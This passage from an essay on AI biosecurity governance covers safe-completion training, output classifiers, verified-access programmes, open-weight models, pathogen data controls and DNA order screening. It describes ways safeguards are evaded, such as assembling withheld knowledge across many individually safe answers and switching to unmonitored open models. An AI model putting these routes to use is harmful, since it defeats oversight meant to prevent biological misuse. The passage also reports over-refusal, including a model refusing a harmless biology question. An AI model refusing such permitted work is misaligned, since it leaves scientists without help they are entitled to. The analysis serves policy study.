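Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complete but clearly dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Its reward is the product of the two scores, which is 0. An equally helpful answer that breaks the policy only slightly might score 0.5 for safety and get a reward of 0.5. A safe answer that leaves out the risky part but suggests a useful alternative might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.7, so the model learns to favour such answers. If OpenAI added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would get the same reward as a perfectly safe but useless one. Multiplying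 the scores also discourages bare refusals, because an unhelpful answer gets little reward however safe it is.

The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or pointing to a safer way of reaching the same goal. Intent still matters, because OpenAI's policy requires the model to refuse if the user states a harmful purpose, even when the information would otherwise be allowed. Not all researchers want to replace refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers the response towards explanation and constructive alternatives.

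Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. On ambiguous prompts from real ChatGPT use, the safe-completion version of the smaller model was safer and slightly more helpful than the refusal-trained version. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to these prompts nine percentage points more often than o3.

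The biology results are less impressive in the cleanest comparison, which is between the twins. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that only sounded worrying, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point on the four-point scale but only matched refusal training on safety. GPT-5 Thinking did much better than o3 on both measures, and graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, GPT-5 Thinking also had a different architecture and training data, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training. The biology results therefore support the claim that a model can help people more without becoming less safe, but they don't show that the method makes answers about biology safer.

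A language model did most of the grading, so OpenAI also asked people, who did not see the company's policy, to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained twin. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. OpenAI chose these reviewers for their record on general knowledge work, which would not necessarily equip them to spot a subtle hint about laboratory work.

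Safe completion often relies on keeping answers general, but Uppaal and colleagues found this protection unreliable. Graders marked an average of 58% of the general answers to ambiguous prompts as unsafe across the models tested, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. The figure was 19% when a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely. For the question about low results, this might mean explaining how to check that a measuring instrument works, instead of giving vague advice on raising the results. The comparison may overstate the risk of general answers, because each model chose how to respond and may have kept general answers for the riskiest prompts.

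OpenAI has continued with the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a "safe completion rate" as its main measure on difficult requests and also tests the model's actions when it works as an agent. The company reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse legitimate ones. But OpenAI still considers who is asking. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company can make Astra refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

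### Screening the answer with a second system

Training makes safe answers more likely but cannot guarantee them. In addition to checking users' questions, developers therefore screen the model's answers, before or after the user sees them. This output screening usually uses a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories such as acceptable and unacceptable. If the classifier flags an answer, the system can stop it or send the conversation for further review.

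Output screening suits ambiguous requests because an answer can be dangerous even when the question is innocent. When a question's wording fits two purposes, a classifier that screens only questions cannot tell them apart, but one that screens answers can check for content the developer has decided to withhold. Directional guidance is still difficult to catch. A sentence of advice may look like ordinary laboratory instruction, and whether it is dangerous may depend on an experiment the user described several messages earlier.

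OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how one developer combines these checks. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having high capability in biology and chemistry. On the two larger models, classifiers monitor internal activity while the model writes and can stop an unsafe answer partway through. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe answers in real time. People do some of the checking later. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that human reviewers work alongside the automated systems and that the company may suspend an account or, in egregious cases, notify the police.

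Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has concentrated on reducing the computation needed for screening so that it can cover all traffic. Its *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that runs a lightweight check of Claude's internal activity on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier, which reads both the user's messages and Claude's replies. This adds about 1% to the computation required, whereas the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives 23% for the previous version. The share of real traffic that the system refuses has fallen from 0.38% to 0.05%. Fewer refusals help ordinary users, but the refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous answers got through.

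### When each answer is acceptable

A developer could approve every answer in a long series and still help someone learn something it would never have disclosed in a single reply. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that censoring particular answers may not stop people from learning what the developer withheld, because knowledge is "compositional" and they can piece it together. The paper concludes that evaluators should consider how much an answer helps someone infer dangerous information, as well as whether the answer itself is dangerous.

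The grading models in OpenAI's reward formula score one response at a time, so a series of answers that were each safe and helpful would earn high rewards even if the answers were harmful in combination. Aluna Labs's fourth step has the same problem if the model reviews each answer separately.

The obvious response is to look at more than one answer. Anthropic's newer system judges an answer in the context of the whole conversation, and OpenAI runs automated checks for unsafe patterns across conversations "that would not be clear from any single moment". With Astra, OpenAI added a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports similar work on context for cybersecurity.

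So far, the evidence that models can recognize harmful intent across a conversation comes mainly from harms unrelated to dual-use research. OpenAI found that Astra did significantly better than the company's earlier models on conversations in which typically no single message revealed a harmful purpose, but those conversations concerned self-harm and violence. A person in distress or planning an attack may reveal a state of mind over time, whereas a series of technical questions about biology may show only that the user has a project, which could be a thesis.

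OpenAI also argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so its safeguards don't have to stop every one. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about accumulation, because a developer can keep someone from assembling a dangerous capability by withholding only some of the essential pieces. But this works only if the withheld pieces are hard to get elsewhere, and a developer can see only what people ask its own models.

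Stricter screening would also hinder harmless users. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* concludes that proper defences will inevitably make models less useful to them. In biology, students and working scientists are the people most likely to ask long runs of connected questions, so a system that flagged such runs would probably inconvenience them first.

If the person asking works at a university, the IRE may be better able than the developer to judge what a series of answers could lead to, because it reads whole proposals. This depends on the IRE reviewing the work at all. The developer may be the only organisation that can see any of the pattern when someone works alone.

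### Whether a developer can review its own product

The 2026 policy requires members of an IRE to have no conflict of interest with the research they review, and encourages institutions to include people from the local community. Members of the ITPRB must also confirm that they have no conflicts, and the panel must publish an annual report on its recommendations. An AI company has no such separation, because it writes the safety policy, trains the model and the classifiers, grades the results and sells the product. Customers complain if its screening is too strict, but quite possibly nobody will find out if it misses dangerous advice.

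Defenders of developer review can point to the outside experts whom companies invite to test their models. OpenAI described the safeguards for GPT-5.6 as its "most robust yet". The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the largest model in the family answered 99% of harmless biology questions correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best systems on the same test refuse more than 90%. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a model trained in safe completion might give a harmless partial answer where the test expects a refusal. Even so, OpenAI's general description would not have led readers to expect a refusal rate of 66%.

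An outside tester can embarrass a developer but has less influence than the federal panel, the ITPRB. The ITPRB makes its recommendation to an agency that can withhold funding, while a tester reports to a company that has already built the model and wants to release it. Research review isn't fully independent either. A university sets up its own IRE and benefits from the grants the IRE helps to secure, so its conflict of interest differs from an AI company's only in degree.

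The developers' better defence is that review would be too slow. A committee could not read each answer before a user saw it, and a model that took 90 days to reply would be useless. But a committee could review the policy that a classifier enforces, the tests that a developer has run and a sample of the borderline answers, much as the ITPRB may audit a sample of attestations. It could start with the testing results that Grinbaum and Adomaitis want developers to publish. For now, a developer would have to volunteer for this review.

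## The case for deciding by who is asking

Even careful screening of a model's answers relies on the text of the conversation. Some people who work on AI safety argue that text alone cannot show whether a model should answer an ambiguous request, because the same answer is harmless when given to one person and dangerous when given to another. They want the developer to find out who is asking before the model gives a specific reply.

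Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about how human antibodies recognise viruses, which a vaccine researcher and someone with a bad purpose could ask in the same words. A model that answers both may help someone dangerous, but refusing both means refusing a legitimate request, which is called over-refusal. Better training wouldn't remove this choice, because the model can't tell from the question which of them is asking.

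A model can look for clues about the user earlier in the conversation, but the user wrote those, and anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. Wybitul therefore wants evidence from outside the conversation that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, a university affiliation or a government certificate. Verified access relies on such evidence: a developer gives sensitive answers only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

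The problem is especially bad in biology because honest work can look alarming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can develop only by growing the pathogen they want to protect people against.

Identity is much easier to check than purpose. A passport shows who somebody is, and a job at a research institute makes an honest purpose more likely, but neither shows why the person asked a particular question. Verified access could still be worthwhile if credentials make an honest purpose likely enough. Most of the disagreement is about how much credentials raise that likelihood, and about the people who can't get them.

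### How the access-control framework would work

Under Wybitul's framework, a model would refuse grey-zone requests by default, and the developer would allow requests on particular subjects from users who had verified certain facts about themselves.

The developer would begin by sorting sensitive knowledge into categories, with help from experts in each field. In biology, the experts could start from the DURC policies and from biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to the danger of a pathogen. But these classify whole organisms and experiments, so the experts would have to break the knowledge involved in each into smaller pieces and judge how often each piece is used for harmless or harmful ends. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves.

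The developer would then decide what users must prove to access each category. In Wybitul's illustration, basic knowledge of pathogens is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and detailed knowledge of viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than two dollars per user. It would do little to show that someone is qualified, but it would leave a record for investigators and might deter some people from asking.

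While the model answers, a classifier identifies which category the answer belongs to, and the system checks whether the user has the right credential. If the user lacks it and the classifier's confidence is high, the model refuses and tells the user which verification would unlock the answer. If its confidence is low, the system might let the model finish but log the exchange in more detail and review the answer before the user sees it.

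If the question about low results came up in a conversation about bean plants on a windowsill, the answer would fall into an open category and the system would check nothing. If earlier messages had described work with a dangerous pathogen, the answer to the same question would be restricted, and the system would require a certificate. The framework depends on the classifier detecting this difference, so it adds to output screening but doesn't replace it.

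Much of this is still a proposal. Wybitul considers three ways of sorting the answers, none of which anyone had tested for this purpose. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be very secure but might mean maintaining dozens of models. It could confine restricted knowledge to special modules within one model and detect when one becomes active, but this is entirely theoretical. Or it could adapt the classifiers developers already use, but these are often less capable than the model they monitor and may miss things.

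Wybitul's best argument concerns over-refusals. A developer could ask for verification only where its model would otherwise refuse, so legitimate users would either gain an answer or be no worse off. Restricting answers that are currently open to everyone has a real downside, but Wybitul argues that it would be limited. Wybitul estimates that even if every query related to pathogens required verification, only about 0.85% of all queries would be affected, not far above the roughly 0.5% that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers refused by mistake.

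That average doesn't show who would be most affected, since nearly all the questions from a laboratory that studies infectious disease might fall in the 0.85%. The comparison is also out of date, because Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse far fewer requests. Still, a scientist has to pass an identity check only once, whereas an overcautious classifier can refuse them every day.

### The programmes that developers run

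The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists user verification as an experimental or proposed safeguard against biological misuse. In 2026 user verification is well beyond that stage, though in a simpler form than Wybitul's. Developers mostly vet whole organisations and then relax the safeguards for them, instead of matching a credential to each category of answer.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its mainstream models, sets the most detailed conditions. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, an affiliation and the authority to apply, and the research must fit their organisation's mission. Customers may use the programme only for "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" work described in their approved application. That work can include supervised scientific education as well as research.

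Most of the oversight evidence OpenAI asks for is about people. Customers attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regularly review who has access, run background checks where appropriate, and have named a person responsible for insider threats. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, the same limit the federal policy sets for investigators. False information on the form is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion. These terms make the customer's promises enforceable, but mainly by OpenAI, which must first find out that someone has broken them.

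OpenAI offers its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, separately. To use it, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Only business customers in the United States qualified at first, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

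Verification changes how much detail users get. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page on access for selected institutions, says the models may give more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. OpenAI also continues to monitor these customers for abuse.

Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards so that anyone can use it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it diverted almost all biology queries to a weaker model. In August it reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly to help people with everyday health and educational questions, but it still diverted requests in virology, toxicology and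 molecular design.

Scientists can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program for access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported in August that the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an alternative in which prompts and answers stay on the customer's own systems, where automated monitoring runs.

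On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. The gap is small across the whole benchmark, but it could be much larger for a virologist, because the safeguards may cover their entire field.

### A review committee's approval as a credential

OpenAI asks for "institutionally authorized" research, which comes close to using the existing review system to decide who gets access. But it doesn't name a committee, and a university could presumably authorise a project just by letting a laboratory proceed. A developer could go further and accept approval by the institution's review entity (IRE) as a credential.

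This approach is attractive because the committee understands the biology, has read the proposal, does not sell AI models and checks the project at least once a year. Scientists would also benefit from bringing a project to the committee, which now mostly brings them delay and paperwork.

But an IRE reviews the wrong projects for this purpose. A laboratory working with a harmless plant virus would have a negative attestation but no approval to show. If developers accepted only approvals, the riskiest projects would find it easiest to get detailed answers. Purely computational projects, whose teams may depend heavily on AI models, might never reach a committee. An institution could instead issue a statement for every project, recording either the committee's approval or its view that none was necessary, but this would add a lot of work for committees that some institutions haven't set up yet.

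A committee's approval also doesn't always cover what a user asks a model. Suppose an IRE approves a study on condition that the team avoids a particular outcome. A month later, a doctoral student on the project asks a model why the results are low, and the model suggests a change that would bring that outcome about. The student's credential and purpose are both genuine, but the committee never approved the change the model suggested.

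A developer could give the model the approved plan and tell it to stay within the limits. The company would then hold a confidential research document, and the model would have to decide within seconds where to draw a boundary that the federal policy leaves vague. Or the committee could read a sample of the team's exchanges at its yearly check. The committee is better placed to judge them, but by then the student might have run the experiment months earlier.

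Since each institution writes its own review procedures, an approval would also mean different things in different places, and a developer could not tell a careful committee from a lax one from the certificate alone. The credential would reliably establish that an accountable institution knows the project exists, which a developer cannot learn from a claim in a chat window, but it would not establish that the institution had approved each answer.

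### Insiders, and the versions they use

A verified scientist may have bad intentions or develop them later. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that vetting may not reliably predict this and that people can pass identity checks using stolen identities. Wybitul argues that the checks need only be strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This is reasonable, but an adversary who passes because they hold a real research post is likely to be unusually skilled, and the developer will have given them more detailed answers than the public gets.

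Developers have some protection because they still block the most dangerous requests and require institutions to monitor their own staff. Their logs would also help investigators trace who asked what. But logs prevent harm only if somebody notices a suspicious pattern in time, and a scientist's questions about a dangerous pathogen will look normal if the scientist's job is to study it.

The risk therefore depends on what the less restricted version can do for a trained person, which developers have not consistently examined. In October 2026, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which sets out five priorities for developers with duties under the Act. The first is to evaluate the biological risks of trusted-access deployments. GovAI found that evaluations had mostly covered the standard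 public version, even though a trusted-access programme may materially change a model's risks.

An evaluation of the public version can't fill this gap. When SecureBio measured how often GPT-5.6 Sol refused high-risk questions, for example, it was testing safeguards that a trusted-access programme may loosen. A useful evaluation would have to test the settings that verified users get, preferably with experienced biologists, and check whether the vetting keeps out the people it should.

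Outsiders have little evidence to rely on in the meantime. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, notes that the company let outside reviewers examine a near-final version of the model for several other kinds of risk, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The critique calls for one because Anthropic's own judgement rested largely on subjective evidence. An undisclosed assessment may exist, but it wouldn't help a university decide whether to trust the programme.

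### People who cannot get verified

These programmes suit large institutions. An independent researcher has no employer to attest to insider controls, and a small laboratory may have no one to run them. In some countries, scientists can't obtain the certificates a developer might ask for. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand until something better exists. This could work for dozens of applicants but would be slow for thousands.

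Companies also choose whom to help through a few other programs. Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* offered possible exemptions from the biology classifiers to projects affected by them. OpenAI pays for selected developers and government partners to use GPT-Rosalind for pandemic preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*.

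Defenders of verified access can say that people who fail to qualify are no worse off than before. This is true only if developers don't tighten the public version once they offer a verified one. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology safeguards in August while it was building its access programme, but one researcher, writing in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), saw the stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 as a step backwards from earlier Opus models.

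Verification also links people's names to their questions, which may reveal unpublished ideas as well as anything suspicious. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and tools such as Anthropic's Clio, which analyses how people use a model while protecting their privacy. But the more thoroughly a developer separates names from questions, the less useful its records are to investigators, and a simple identity check deters misuse mainly because people could be traced. Keeping records for a short, fixed period is a fair compromise, though a patient wrongdoer could spread their questions over a longer period.

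### Models that no provider can gate

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then download them and run the model privately, so no provider sees their questions. A company that hosts the model for others could ask customers for identification, but a user who objected could go to another host or run the model privately.

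The post on bede.im describes a small test of what this means for scientists. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models how a method for removing human cells from patient samples works. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. Quick gave the highest score, 85%, to the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the latter for an answer that cost five cents. Claude Opus 5 scored 75%.

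This was one harmless question with one expert grading the answers, so it doesn't show that open-weight models would help with dangerous work. It does show how a verification requirement can fail in practice. An honest scientist who is refused has no need to apply for verification if a free alternative gives a good answer, and someone with a bad purpose has even less reason to apply. Once either of them switches to the alternative, the developer trying to watch for misuse no longer sees their requests in its logs.

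The usual reply is that only the most capable models need to be limited to verified users. Anthropic justifies its restrictions on Fable 5 partly by its finding that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. On that reasoning, verified access keeps those capabilities from malicious users until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. The delay could be valuable if governments and laboratories use it to prepare, but a developer's restrictions can't extend it. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them or check who is using them, so any limit on what the model knows has to be in place before release.

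## The case for controlling data, laboratories and DNA orders instead

Some biosecurity specialists would rely mainly on controlling the data that developers use to train AI models, and the DNA, equipment and laboratories that people need to act on a model's answers. These may be easier to control than the conversations themselves, because people ask models a vast number of questions in private, and neither the wording of an ambiguous question nor the asker's credentials can establish its purpose.

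Most advocates concentrate on one of these points. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the most worrying data before AI developers can get it. It notes that AI safety research usually deals with later stages, such as training, access to model weights, and refusals. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every route to engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic genetic material, and only a few companies in a few countries can make the complex kinds.

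### Dual-use capabilities of concern

Before restricting any data, somebody has to decide which abilities a model should not acquire too easily. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, base their answer on DURC policy. The paper mainly covers biological AI models, which developers train on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions in words, one of these models typically takes a sequence from a scientist and returns a prediction or a new design.

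A dual-use capability of concern is an ability of an AI model that corresponds to a kind of experiment DURC reviewers already worry about. For example, reviewers look for experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, so evaluators would test whether a model can predict or design more transmissible variants. Pannu and colleagues apply the DURC categories to computational work in biology, whereas Grinbaum and Adomaitis adapted them to AI by replacing the biology with disinformation and cyberattacks.

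Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to test a model's capabilities before its release instead of working through a list of pathogens. Lists are slow to change and may make people feel safer than they are, though they would still use lists to control access to whole organisms. The July 2026 research policy also moved away from lists, but it mostly leaves purely computational work alone.

Evaluators would begin with capabilities that could cause a pandemic, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. Toxins would come later because, although they can kill many people, they don't spread from one victim to the next. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that this priority differs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common, smaller accidents.

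Testing a model's capabilities avoids the problem of ambiguous wording, because evaluators ask what the model could do for anyone. But the result applies to the whole model, so while it might justify restricting the model or its training data, it can't show whether to answer a particular student's question. Testing was also at an early stage when Pannu and colleagues wrote, and nobody had published an independent biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

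### Five levels of pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose restricting biological data according to what a model could learn from it. They divide it into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name imitates the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data |
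| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and stability, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect people |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms |

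BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone, and controls would tighten at each level above it. Providers could log who uses the data and look for unusual downloads. For the most sensitive data, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would send their code to the system, and only results that passed a check could leave. Anyone who trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to leave the model's weights in the system. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patient records, but nobody has run one for training large AI models.

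The proposal covers only newly created data, and governments would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues add that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering.

They cite three results as evidence that the data matters. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, left viral proteins out of its training data, and ESM3 then did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which works with whole genomes, left out the viruses that infect complex organisms, and Evo 2 then did poorly at predicting how changes to a human virus would affect the virus's fitness. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, its predictions about such viruses improved.

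The last result strengthens the case that the missing data caused the weakness, because the ability came back when the data did. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports the same weakness in the first version of Evo. The result also shows that leaving data out gives only temporary protection if the data and the model's weights are both public. This is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control access to the data itself, which would work even if a developer published a model. They suggest that good data controls would make open release less worrying.

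However, these experiments mostly tested sequence data, which the proposal puts near the bottom of the scale. The highest levels are for functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or one of its parts does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data contributes most to dangerous capabilities, because biology is too complicated to predict from sequences alone. They admit that some models already predict viral fitness this way, and that the levels would need revising if models learned to generalise well from sequence data, much of which is already public.

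The proposal would also do little about the student who asks a chatbot why the results are low. Language models learn laboratory advice largely from textbooks, papers and websites, all of which would fall in BDL-0. A chatbot might therefore give dangerous directional guidance without having processed any restricted data. Data controls could still limit what it can offer, because chatbots increasingly run biological AI models for users, and weaker biological models would give them less to pass on.

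Scientists may resist the restrictions too. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes how Google DeepMind first offered its protein model AlphaFold 3 only through a website, then released the code and agreed to share the weights with eligible non-commercial scientists after researchers complained. AlphaFold 3 is not a pathogen model, but the episode suggests that useful scientific tools are hard to keep closed when researchers expect openness.

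### Agreeing on the response in advance

Restricting data too early can slow useful research, but waiting for proof of danger may mean acting after a tool has spread. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Berke, Haydon and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy institute RAND, proposes an "if-then" framework meant to avoid both problems. The framework lists hazardous capabilities that a biological tool might acquire, gives each one a risk threshold and a policy response, and includes steps policymakers can take to prepare.

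As a hypothetical example, a government might require a developer to limit access to a tool to approved users only if the tool could predict a certain property of viruses with more than a stated accuracy. The government could also watch for early signs of that capability, such as the release of a dataset that would make it easier to build.

The framework is meant to tie safeguards to specific advances in these tools, which Berke and colleagues say no existing mechanism does. They also say current rules can't respond to a new hazard in anything close to real time. With an if-then rule, the planned interagency group on AI and biology, which is only meant to monitor developments, would know when to act.

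The idea has support among specialists. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* reports that experts at a workshop strongly favoured concrete triggers tied to predefined responses, and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with measurable indicators. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, also calls for clear triggers before a crisis, arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

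Choosing what to measure is harder. In 2023 the US government required developers to report any model that they trained with more than 10²³ computing operations, mainly on biological sequences. It withdrew the rule in January 2025. Computing power is easy to count, but the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) calls it a poor proxy for risk and prefers thresholds based on capability. The experiments with viral data support that view, since a model trained with a lot of computing power can still be weak on viruses if its developers excluded viral data.

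A capability threshold needs a good test and somebody with the authority to act on the result, and it needs to apply before anyone publishes the model's weights. Combinations of tools make this harder, because each tool might stay under its threshold while the combination exceeds it. Pannu and colleagues noted that no study had yet assessed how the risk changes when someone connects a language model, a biological model and laboratory robots.

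### How suppliers screen DNA orders

A design on a computer cannot infect anyone. To turn it into something physical, scientists usually order synthetic DNA from a company or make it on a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that produces DNA in the laboratory. Screening happens at this stage, when software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If the order matches, the supplier can ask for more information, refuse the order or report it.

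Screening of DNA orders began in industry. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private organisations had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. In 2024 the government required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. A year later, the executive order that led to the July 2026 research policy also required agencies to revise or replace this framework.

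The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains what it requires. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

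- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA
- use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify its customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A new benchtop synthesizer must block any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the institution. The policy takes effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

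*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, describes this as a change from voluntary practice to a mandatory rule. That slightly overstates the novelty, because the 2024 framework was already a condition of funding. The more important change is that NIST will now test suppliers, who used to vouch for themselves. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move to verification real progress.

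Screening DNA orders has a clear advantage when requests to a chatbot are ambiguous, because the supplier can examine the DNA itself. If a chatbot tells the student with low results to try a different gene and the student orders it, the supplier doesn't need to see the conversation or guess what the question meant. Screening works equally well if the advice came from a supervisor, a textbook or an open-weight model.

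An order that matches a sequence of concern is still ambiguous, because vaccine researchers legitimately need DNA from dangerous pathogens. The supplier must decide whether the customer has a good reason, much as an AI developer does with verified access. But a supplier has more time than a chatbot, can ask for documents, and has far fewer cases to consider.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues are concerned instead that screening against a list can't detect a threat nobody has listed. They want suppliers to use software that predicts what a sequence does, and they argue that AI-designed sequences will make this more urgent. Their report came out in August, before the new policy. NIST is to maintain both a list and an algorithm for identifying sequences of concern, which leaves room for predictive software if the predictions become reliable enough.

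### Buyers outside the federal rules

The new policy does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who use private money. It encourages screening all orders, but NTI points out that nothing enforces this. Suppliers with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone. Those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they compete on price with suppliers that do.

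The November policy therefore misses most of the people whom the July research policy misses. A hobbyist with no grant has no IRE and no duty to use a certified supplier. This weakens the claim that physical checks can make up for missing oversight elsewhere, at least until the law changes.

NTI wants Congress to require verified screening by every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, whoever the customer is. Both chambers have bills with bipartisan support. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would cover every company selling to US customers and test their screening with simulated attacks. NTI reports that major US suppliers have endorsed a rule for the whole market. Scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called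 for mandatory screening in an open letter in June, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a US law might also lead suppliers in other countries to adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep their American customers.

Screening may be useful even if it isn't universal. IFP estimates that it would meaningfully reduce risk if about 80% of commercial suppliers screened and a dangerous buyer couldn't tell which ones did. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets targets for 2030 on this basis. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Another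 goal is for DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

If 80% of suppliers screened orders and 90% of those caught a dangerous one, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would be caught about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Screening would therefore stop most such orders, but about 28% would get through. Any further protection would have to come from the buyer's fear of being reported to the FBI, which may deter a cautious person more than a reckless one.

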